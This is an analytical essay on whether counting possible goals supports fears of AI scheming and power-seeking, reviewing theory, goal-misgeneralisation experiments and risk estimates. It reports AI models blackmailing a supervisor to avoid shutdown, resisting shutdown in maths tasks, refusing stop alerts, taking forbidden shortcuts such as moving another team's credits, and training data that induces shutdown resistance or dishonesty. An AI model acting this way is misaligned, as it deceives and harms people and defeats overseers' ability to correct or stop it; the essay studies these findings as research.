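odds that training ends in A rather than B = (volume of A/volume of B) × (density in A/density in B),

where density measures how strongly training concentrates its results in a region, relative to the starting distribution. If training sampled fairly from all the settings that fit the data, the density factor would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and suggest the weaker hypothesis that volume matters more than density.

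Suppose schemers fill ten times as much volume as honest AIs that score equally well. If training is a hundred times as likely to land in a given volume of honest AIs as in an equal volume of schemers, the odds of a schemer are 10 to 100, or a probability of about 9%. Using volume alone, the estimate would be 91%. Nobody has measured either ratio for scheming.

Measuring the region around a single network isn't enough to find the first factor, because a class of networks can fill a large volume even if each member's region is small. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* makes this point about ordinary networks. It matters more for schemers, because the argument is that there are many kinds of them.

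The same paper shows that the largest region doesn't always contain the best networks. The researchers trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All of the networks fitted the 1% set, but those trained on more data did far better on new images. These better networks occupied much smaller regions among the settings that fit the 1% set, which could explain why training on that set never found them. Adding data shrank nearly all the regions, but those with worse networks shrank faster.

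More data could help against unwanted goals in the same way if networks with those goals got the new examples wrong. It would help much less against a schemer, which would try to get every new example right.

### Goals that fit the training rewards

Krakovna and Kramar instead restrict which goals to count. They assume that a trained agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. For example, if an agent always finds a coin at the end of a game level, the set includes both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end.

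They then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where one action shuts it down and all the others keep it running. They also assume that it can't get back to any situation from training. The rewards of the states that now lie ahead played no part in training, so rearranging them in any way wouldn't change what the agent would have done there. Every rearrangement therefore gives another goal in the set.

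From here the proof resembles Turner and Tadepalli's. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Let V be the number of visits that the agent can expect to make to one of these states, with later visits counting for less. If shutting down is the best choice, then

reward for shutdown ≥ V × reward for the other state.

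If V is more than 1, the shutdown reward must be the larger of the two. Swapping the rewards makes returning to the other state worth V times the larger reward and shutting down worth only the smaller one, so the agent does better to stay on. If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n in every n + 1 goals then favour staying on, which is three quarters if there are three such states and 99% if there are 99.

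V is more than 1 only if the agent cares enough about the future. Suppose it could visit some state every tenth step. With a discount rate of 0.9, V is about 0.6 and the proof can't use that state, but with a rate of 0.95, V is about 1.6 and the proof can use it.

Their assumption that no reward is negative also matters more than it might seem. If an agent received a penalty at every step it stayed on, it would often prefer to stop. In many models, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, but here shutdown ends all further rewards, so it matters whether rewards are positive or negative.

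The theorem shows that most training-compatible goals favour staying on. To turn this into a prediction about an agent, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks the agent's goal at random from this set, with every goal equally likely. This is premise (2) applied to a smaller set of goals. They call it a simplifying assumption and would like future work to examine it.

Treating every arrangement of rewards in new situations as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it implies that nothing the agent learned in training affects what it will want there. The same assumption about functions would imply that a network that had learned to add 992 pairs of numbers would do no better than chance on other pairs.

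A modest preference in training can change the result. Suppose that each goal that favours shutdown is k times as likely as each goal that favours staying on. With n goals of the second kind for each one of the first, the probability that the agent stays on is

n/(n + k).

With n = 3, the agent stays on 75% of the time if k is 1 but about 23% if k is 10. With n = 99, it stays on about 91% of the time if k is 10 and 50% if k is 99. Training could also favour staying on, in which case the theorem would understate the danger. So a large n makes the conclusion more robust, but how large k might be depends on real training.

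It is also doubtful that any situation is new to a language model in the sense the theorem requires. A model has not been switched off during training, but it has read thousands of stories and arguments about machines being switched off. That might lead it to accept shutdown or to resist it, and the theorem covers neither case. Krakovna and Kramar do show that an agent can behave well in training and still resist shutdown later, even if it never schemes. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, where the agent has a goal that happened to lead to the right behaviour in every situation it had met.

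### "Many ways to perform well in training"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a less formal argument about the same gap on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI might pursue something its developers never trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI trained to paint a barn red, for example, might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these preferences could get the barn painted, but they would lead to different results if the AI became much more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely end up with a mixture of such preferences. On another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they expect such an AI to pursue something that seems pointless to us, with human extinction as a side effect.

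Davis objected that this reasoning would also rule out deep learning's existing successes. Image classifiers, speech synthesisers and assistants can perform well in training in many ways, most of which would fail on new inputs, yet these systems usually generalise well enough to be useful. He added that training on a few varied examples had fixed a well-known failure in the coin game, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those examples.

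He also questioned what counting contributes once the possibilities have unequal weights. Your lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6 (the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.03), even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter because the tosses have made nearly all of them very unlikely.

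One defender answered that counting still works if one weights each possibility by its relative probability. The defender argued that a weighted count would predict both that networks generalise and that they end up with unwanted goals, and that the success of deep learning is therefore no objection to counting.

The defender didn't give such an estimate, though, and Davis could reasonably ask why it would allow an assistant to follow instructions in a new language but make good goals so unlikely. The answer can't just be that there are many unwanted possibilities, because that is true in both cases.

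Defenders have two better answers. One is that Davis's examples allow for mistakes. People can use an image classifier that is wrong 3% of the time, and an assistant that occasionally misunderstands them is still helpful. But if an AI were powerful enough to reshape the world according to its preferences, a small difference between those preferences and ours might be disastrous, so ordinary success might not be good enough. How small a difference would be disastrous is also disputed.

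Byrnes gives the other answer, which is that image classifiers and simple game-playing agents can't scheme, so their successes don't show what training would do to an AI that can. Davis had at first given Belrose and Pope's essay the highest possible rating, a 9, for its comparison with overfitting, but he lowered it to 1 after reading Byrnes's reply.

Davis accepted that alignment might still be hard and that the simplest way of generalising might not be the one we want, as in the alarm example. But he argued that "you don't get what you want out of training" is a poor general objection to a method that so often gives people roughly what they want.

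Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current systems are helpful to most users most of the time. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they reply that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger motives would both be helpful in typical cases. They say we can tell the two apart only in unusual cases, where their motives would lead to different behaviour.

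## What trained systems show about their motives

To find out which goal a system has learned, researchers put it in a situation where the likely goals would lead to different actions. The first clear results came from a simple video game.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a large variety of levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.1% of levels, hardly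 more than the 55.5% for a program that moved right at random.

The agent may not have had a single goal, because two parts of it had learned different substitutes for the coin. One part chose actions, and the other, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them.

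Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

People who expect alignment to be hard point out that the reward in CoinRun was exactly right and training still produced the wrong goal, while their opponents note that a small change to the data largely fixed it. But the researchers already knew which two things their levels had failed to separate, and could easily make levels that separated them. Even then, a small change was not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

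These experiments also bear on premise (2), that training picks a goal as if at random. Countless goals fit levels in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. If training had drawn evenly from all of them, agents with different random starting parameters should have ended up with different goals, but the same behaviour appeared across several training runs in each experiment. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the inductive bias of the network and training method. Counting the goals that fit the training data would not have predicted this preference.

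Another of their games is closer to the argument about power. An agent collects keys in a maze to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to look for more keys. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it had.

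The keys were at first a means to an end, but the agent now pursued them even when they no longer served that end. Ngo and colleagues expect this kind of outcome if training tasks keep rewarding an AI for acquiring resources. Such an AI wouldn't need to work out that resources are useful for its goals before pursuing them.

### Understanding what people want

Thorstad accepts that rewards and goals can go wrong in these ways, but thinks we can learn little from small game-playing agents about systems that understand human writing. In one example, developers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system stood the red brick on its end, then let it fall. A language model would know what the developers had meant. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, it answered that hoarding keys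 would be counterproductive, since only opened chests earned points. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

Thorstad also asks how bad the error would have to be. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that disempowering them hardly mattered. Thorstad says that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to this.

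The usual reply is that understanding a value is not the same as having it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's assurances of friendliness are weak evidence, because developers trained it until it gave them. They add, again by counting goals, that most of the possible goals that would make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role would turn out badly if it pursued them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer that the same argument would apply to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most of the possible reasons for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence.

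The comparison with the colleague shows why the count alone should not worry us, but we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about why people share food. We know much less about why a network produces friendly text. Thorstad's argument also works better against misspecified instructions than against misgeneralisation. A system that understands what people mean is unlikely to give everyone tumours because someone told it to cure cancer quickly. But the key-collecting agent collected keys because training had given it a tendency to do so, not because it had misread an instruction. An AI could have an unwanted tendency and still be able to explain exactly why its developers would object. To test for such tendencies, researchers have to look at what a model does, particularly when breaking a rule would help it.

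### Threats of shutdown and replacement

The best-known test of this kind comes from Anthropic. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how researchers gave a Claude 4 model access to fictional emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

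This shows that a model can blackmail someone without being told to, but it is much harder to say why it did so. The emails contained a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret, as in a thriller, so the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) lists role-play among the main problems with such tests. It also notes that in the Anthropic experiments, making the models more or less convinced that they were being tested changed their behaviour.

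Thorstad describes a simpler experiment that produced higher rates. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

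Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer requests. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained how to comply. They also stopped when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more in that case. The result suggests that the models had mostly been trying to finish the maths problems and had not understood that the shutdown took priority.

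This is still a small case of instrumental convergence. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model may keep running only because it has work left to do. But while the robot's only goal is chess, these models were also influenced by what people asked of them, and clear instructions usually determined what they did.

Thorstad adds that the maths experiment was one study of one task, and that it harmed nobody. He regards most of the results for the other 12 models, except Grok 4's, as evidence against widespread resistance. His reading is fair when the models have clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at very high rates without such instructions.

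### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. They gave ten models seven kinds of office and computing work, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget is short. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Some shortcuts involved acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, while others were just useful ways to break a rule. The prompts didn't mention the shortcut, but the models could discover it from the files and tools. Each model did every task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, making 1,680 runs in all.

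The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The conditions made a large difference:

| Shortcut | Other conditions | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | Same, with the task called critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | Same, with existential stakes as well | 3 (1.4%) |
| Policy vague | Official procedure works | 14 (6.7%) |
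| Permitted | Shortcut useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted | Shortcut useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden | Official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The models rarely took a shortcut that didn't help with the task, even when they had permission. They took a forbidden one far more often when there was no other way to finish. This is good evidence that the models took shortcuts partly because they were useful, and were not just imitating rule-breaking wherever they saw an opportunity. But the shortcuts were useful for a task the researchers had set, so the results don't show that the models had hidden goals of their own.

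The models seldom broke the rules out of ignorance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues checked the records of all 86 runs and confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened the policy or another document setting out the limits before exceeding them. Opening a document doesn't prove that the model took it in, but the finding gives some support to the reply to Thorstad, since a model can have the relevant rule in its context and still break it.

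Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of their runs. In one task where the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and said the finance department would sort it out later. In the same task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished. A count of possible goals is the same for every developer, so it can't explain these differences.

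The Gemini models' behaviour also depended on the prompt. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the highest rates, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent plans against users, but they say their tests record behaviour and cannot reveal a model's underlying goals. Only 11 runs contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, though it may have suspected one in other runs without writing it down.

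*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found even lower rates in tests that put seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them (1.4% of tasks). After this review, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the Gemini cases were probably confusion, because the model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before it received instructions.

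In some runs, the researchers warned the models that they would terminate them if too many tasks failed. This did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat, but mostly by repairing its failed tasks, and it openly said why. So an AI can pursue survival as an instrumental goal just by working harder.

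The low overall rate depends on what counts as power-seeking. During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert that told the model to stop work and included the correct verification code. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The study defines power-seeking to include resisting termination, but it puts these refusals in a separate category. Counting them would have made the headline figure much higher. But the models said they doubted that the alerts were genuine, and a model that stopped work for anyone who had a code would also be a problem.

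These results fit poorly with the idea that current models want survival or power for its own sake. Threats had little effect on power-seeking, while clear instructions and the usefulness of a shortcut mattered a great deal. A strong tendency to finish assigned tasks explains more, and developers directly reward tendencies of this kind. But the tests don't show how the tendency arose, because they began after training had ended. The strongest models of late 2026 are also more capable than any in these two studies, and none of the tasks offered a chance of large or lasting power.

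### When ordinary data changes a model's character

Researchers can change a model's training to find out where a motive came from. Marks and colleagues describe a surprising result called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code when asked for ordinary code may also start to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Nobody trained it to say such things, and writing insecure code is not a means of taking over the world.

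The effect depends on what the training examples imply about whoever wrote the code. If the requests are changed to ask for the same insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who writes them on request is only following instructions. On their account, training on unrequested flaws makes the model more likely to play a malicious character.

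In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) show how hard the side effects of training data can be to foresee. They assembled 6,575 small sets of training data that look ordinary but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Many of the sets had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other developers. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of the sets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

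Ye and colleagues searched for these sets deliberately, so the number they found doesn't show how often such data occurs by accident. They do report an accidental case, in which data meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Its developers discovered this only after release.

These findings give some support to people who doubt that developers can control what goals their systems learn. If experts can read the training data and still predict its side effects little better than chance, developers' good intentions are not enough to ensure good results. But the outcome isn't random, because in the same study a leading language model predicted the side effects of the same 64 sets with 86% accuracy. The data therefore contains patterns that people had missed. As such predictions improve, there is less reason to rely on a count of possible goals.

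Developers can also create a wish to survive more directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on answers that argued against shutdown because it would lose unfinished work and knowledge of the user, then tested them in 36 new situations involving shutdown or replacement. In the example the paper gives, the model argued clearly for its own continuation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. Such a model seeks to survive because it learned to from its training examples, whatever its other goals are.

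### Power-seeking as a trait of character

On Marks and colleagues' account, a language model plays a character it learned from human writing, so dangerous behaviour, including power-seeking, should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The probability of power-seeking would then depend on which characters are common in the training data and which of them later training brings out, and only a little on how many possible goals would make power useful.

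This is not entirely reassuring, because fiction is full of machines that want to take over. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in the later stages of training rewarded this goal. The far more likely source is the standard story about a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. They also cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the early training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

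Barnett and colleagues also argue that the incidents Yudkowsky and Soares present as signs of alien motives, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, fit a theory of human-like motives better, because people do all of these things. One reader of their essay replied that a superintelligent human might be disastrous too. If so, the incidents bear more on what a dangerous AI would be like than on whether we should expect one.

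Even an AI with a good character may want some kinds of power. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on three sets of principles. One described a virtuous agent that values its own dignity and independence, another an agent that exists to serve human authority, and the third was a general code of helpfulness and harmlessness. The more they trained models to be virtuous, the more those models accepted ideas such as gaining resources, improving their own abilities and being free from constant monitoring. The subservient models accepted these ideas least, but people could most easily get them to help with harmful requests.

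The title overstates the result. Wanting less supervision is much weaker than wanting to disempower humanity, and the training data for some of the models included examples about the attitudes the researchers later tested. The experiment does show that a model's attitude to power can depend on the character its developers choose. It also gives reason to doubt that moral training would always reduce power-seeking, since many admirable people would object to being switched off without an explanation.

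Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. The network might have aims of its own and play the helpful assistant only when that serves those aims. *From personas to intentions*, a forum post on motives, argues that most methods for studying these characters describe how a model behaves in familiar situations, without looking for evidence that could distinguish between possible motives.

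### Motives that get themselves selected

Another account starts from what training rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat an AI as a collection of tendencies that compete for influence over its actions. Training strengthens the tendencies that lead to highly rewarded behaviour. They therefore predict an AI's motives by considering which ones would have caused the behaviour that training selects. They describe three kinds of motive that could cause this behaviour equally well, and each leads to a different prediction about power.

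Some AIs might want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as remaining in use. Mallen and Shlegeris expect these AIs to keep doing whatever earns approval after release, which would make them easier to control, though not safe. Others might be schemers, which would earn reward in training and seek long-term power after release. An AI might also have a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn a high reward, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing people when it chats. Some patchworks might lead an AI to seize power given the chance, while with others it would behave much as it did in training.

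In this account, instrumental convergence explains what a schemer would do, but not how likely training is to produce one. Mallen and Shlegeris also distinguish two ways an AI might come to seek resources. If gathering resources helps it complete its training tasks, reward strengthens that habit directly, as it did for the agent that collected keys. A desire for power in the distant future leads to reward only through scheming.

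Selection doesn't fully determine an AI's motives, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider what else might make a motive likely. They list the large number of goals that could lead to scheming, the extra reasoning scheming takes, and the influence of early training on human writing. They also note that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward. One reader of the post objected to including the number of goals even as one factor among several.

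The account gives a clear reason to worry about flawed rewards. If an AI can sometimes score higher by disobeying its developers, then training favours motives other than the one they intended. The account is less useful for interpreting the experiments on shortcuts, because an AI that wanted reward, one with a patchwork of habits and a schemer that saw no reason to behave better might all have moved the other team's credits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, makes the same point about models that cheat on their tasks. If a model cheats because it has a general desire for reward, a more capable version might look for new and more dangerous ways to get it, whereas a habit of cheating that suited the training tasks is much less likely to lead to such behaviour.

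One proposed test is to offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, and to give it good reason to believe the offer. A model that wants reward should accept, even if this leads its developers to retrain it. A well-behaved model should refuse, but so should one that wants to stay in use, and a capable schemer would have the same reason to refuse. The test could therefore expose some unwanted motives while missing the kind that Mallen and Shlegeris consider most dangerous.

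The follow-up post also concedes that selection in training may not be the main source of an AI's motives. People's motives depend heavily on culture and their own reflection, as well as on natural selection. As AI systems gain longer memories and communicate more with one another, their motives may keep changing after developers have finished testing them.

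## What the criticism does to risk estimates

An estimate of the risk from AI combines the probabilities of several events, and a count of goals is relevant to only some of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the risk into six steps and gave each a probability, so readers can check how much the total depends on that count.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He considers the risk of an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

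Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to estimate the probability of each of the same steps. Carlsmith gives their figures from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true, and the deadline for every step is 2070.

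| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
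| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking AI, so it is not a direct update of the first.

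Carlsmith describes his numbers as unstable. When he used low and then high values for all six steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that long chains of steps can push estimates down, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and every extra step lowers the result. As a check, he tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

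### Where the count enters

According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for steps 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence. The argument for step 4 is that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and the argument for step 3 is that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. He claims that an AI that already plans in pursuit of an objective its developers didn't intend will by default seek power in at least some situations. He treats this as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, an AI running an electrical grid might wrongly send all the electricity to one of two towns, yet never consider hacking into more computers to do it better. Training could produce such an AI, since developers would penalise any power-seeking they saw. But the AI would have to keep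 ignoring plans it knew would work, which Carlsmith thinks could be hard to arrange.

To explain why an AI would have an unintended objective at all, Carlsmith relies mainly on two problems with training. One is that developers reward a substitute for what they want. In one experiment, people rated how well a simulated hand grasped an object, and the AI learned to place the hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The other is goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Carlsmith retells an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved among trees that hid them from predators. They became so attached to the trees that, once past breeding age, they starved rather than leave them.

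Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect the second problem. A substitute objective may be simpler to learn than the intended one. It may also give faster feedback, as curiosity does in a game where the real reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. The third reason is a short form of the counting argument for scheming. He then adds that the AIs that perform best might be those that care about what training measures.

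The count is therefore one of several reasons for step 3, and Carlsmith had already given that step a probability of only 40%. He thought that penalising visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system needs to behave well only in the situations it will meet. He bases step 4 mostly on human behaviour. He expects some developers to be careless and others to feel pressure to keep up, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. But he also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

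### Taking the count out

Suppose a reader decides that the count provided half the probability of step 3 and half that of step 4. The two figures fall to 20% and 32.5%, and the total becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.325 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3%. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured how much of either figure comes from the count. It probably cuts too much, because step 4 already assumes that step 3 is true. A reader who grants that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones has less need of a count to believe that some of them will do damage. Halving step 3 alone gives 2.6%.

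The other steps matter just as much to the total. Carlsmith chose the first two figures in 2021. A reader who now considers both steps certain would get 9.9% from the remaining four, or 2.5% after both halvings. This is about half the original estimate, even though the reader has given up much of the argument.

The superforecasters put the total risk at 1%, although multiplying their estimates for the individual steps gives only about 0.2%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about step 3, which relies most on the counting argument, and far less worried about what would follow, so their low total doesn't come from doubting that alignment is hard. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he regards step 6 as partly a question of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

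### Some power and enough power

The drop between steps 4 and 5 in the superforecasters' figures matches a gap that Thorstad considers central. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue things like power far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

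Carlsmith acknowledges this gap. He observes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control, and he gives step 5 a probability of only 40%. Thorstad objects that the arguments for crossing the gap are weak. If he is right, the estimate could fall a lot. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with the superforecasters' 5% and changing nothing else reduces the total to 0.6%, a bigger cut than halving the probabilities of both steps that rely on instrumental convergence.

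Defenders can reply that how much power an agent seeks depends on how hard it is to get. Carlsmith points out that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI far more capable than people might find great power easy to gain. It would still need a use for that much power, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that most goals don't provide one. An AI might also do better with methods suited to its task than with a general strategy of gaining power. The paper answers that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, and that extreme power would serve many such goals better than moderate power.

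This reply relies on what companies will want to build, so it avoids the problem with counting. The reply isn't decisive, because a company can want an AI that works on a project indefinitely without wanting one that would do anything to advance it. Training might not preserve that difference, which is the alignment problem again.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a stronger claim than Carlsmith's argument requires. It concerns a wide range of agents, whereas step 4 requires only that some of the deployed systems seek power. If developers released 100 systems and each had an independent 0.5% chance of seeking power on a large scale, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 39%. (Systems with similar training would probably share faults, so the chances would not be independent.) Step 5 is also about the combined effect of all such systems, and many AIs could together leave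 people with no control even if none wanted to rule the world. But if only one system in 100 seeks power, people could use the other 99 to help stop it.

Tarsney thinks that precise probabilities in one sense don't matter, because an argument can fall well short of showing that power-seeking is likely and still leave a serious danger. He writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". The 50% is not his estimate, and he says he has given no argument that real AIs will have anything like random goals.

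Thorstad's gap still affects how serious the danger is. If there were a 50% chance of power-seeking on the scale of step 4, the probability of catastrophe would be 19% using Carlsmith's figures for the last two steps, but 1% using the superforecasters' figures. Tarsney would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success was limited and it had much to lose by failing, and counting goals provides little evidence about that.

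### What a low estimate of scheming requires

Estimates of scheming differ much more widely. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's figure in *Scheming AIs* is about 25%.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Carlsmith's 25% is for a capable AI that has goals and understands its situation. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of getting such an AI could accept his figure and add only 2.5 percentage points to an overall estimate. But most of the disagreement remains, because Belrose and Pope also reject his reasons for expecting scheming in such an AI.

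Rejecting a bad argument removes the support it gave its conclusion, but isn't evidence for the opposite one. If a laboratory discovers that a patient's positive test came from someone else's blood, she is as likely to be ill as she was before the test.

The same reasoning applies to scheming. Suppose someone puts the probability at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and then decides that the count had tripled the odds. Without the count, the odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If the count had multiplied the odds by ten, they fall to 1 to 30, or about 3%. Belrose and Pope's estimate is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Dropping the count would bring someone from 25% to that figure only if the count had multiplied the odds by 333.

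Belrose and Pope could answer that scheming is an odd, specific behaviour, and that hypotheses of this kind deserve little credence until evidence supports them. This is reasonable up to a point. In his earlier report, Carlsmith called active deception a fairly specific behaviour and was unsure how common it would be. But rejecting the principle of indifference doesn't lead to a figure of 0.1%, because it leaves no default probability for scheming, high or low. A very low estimate therefore needs evidence about what training does.

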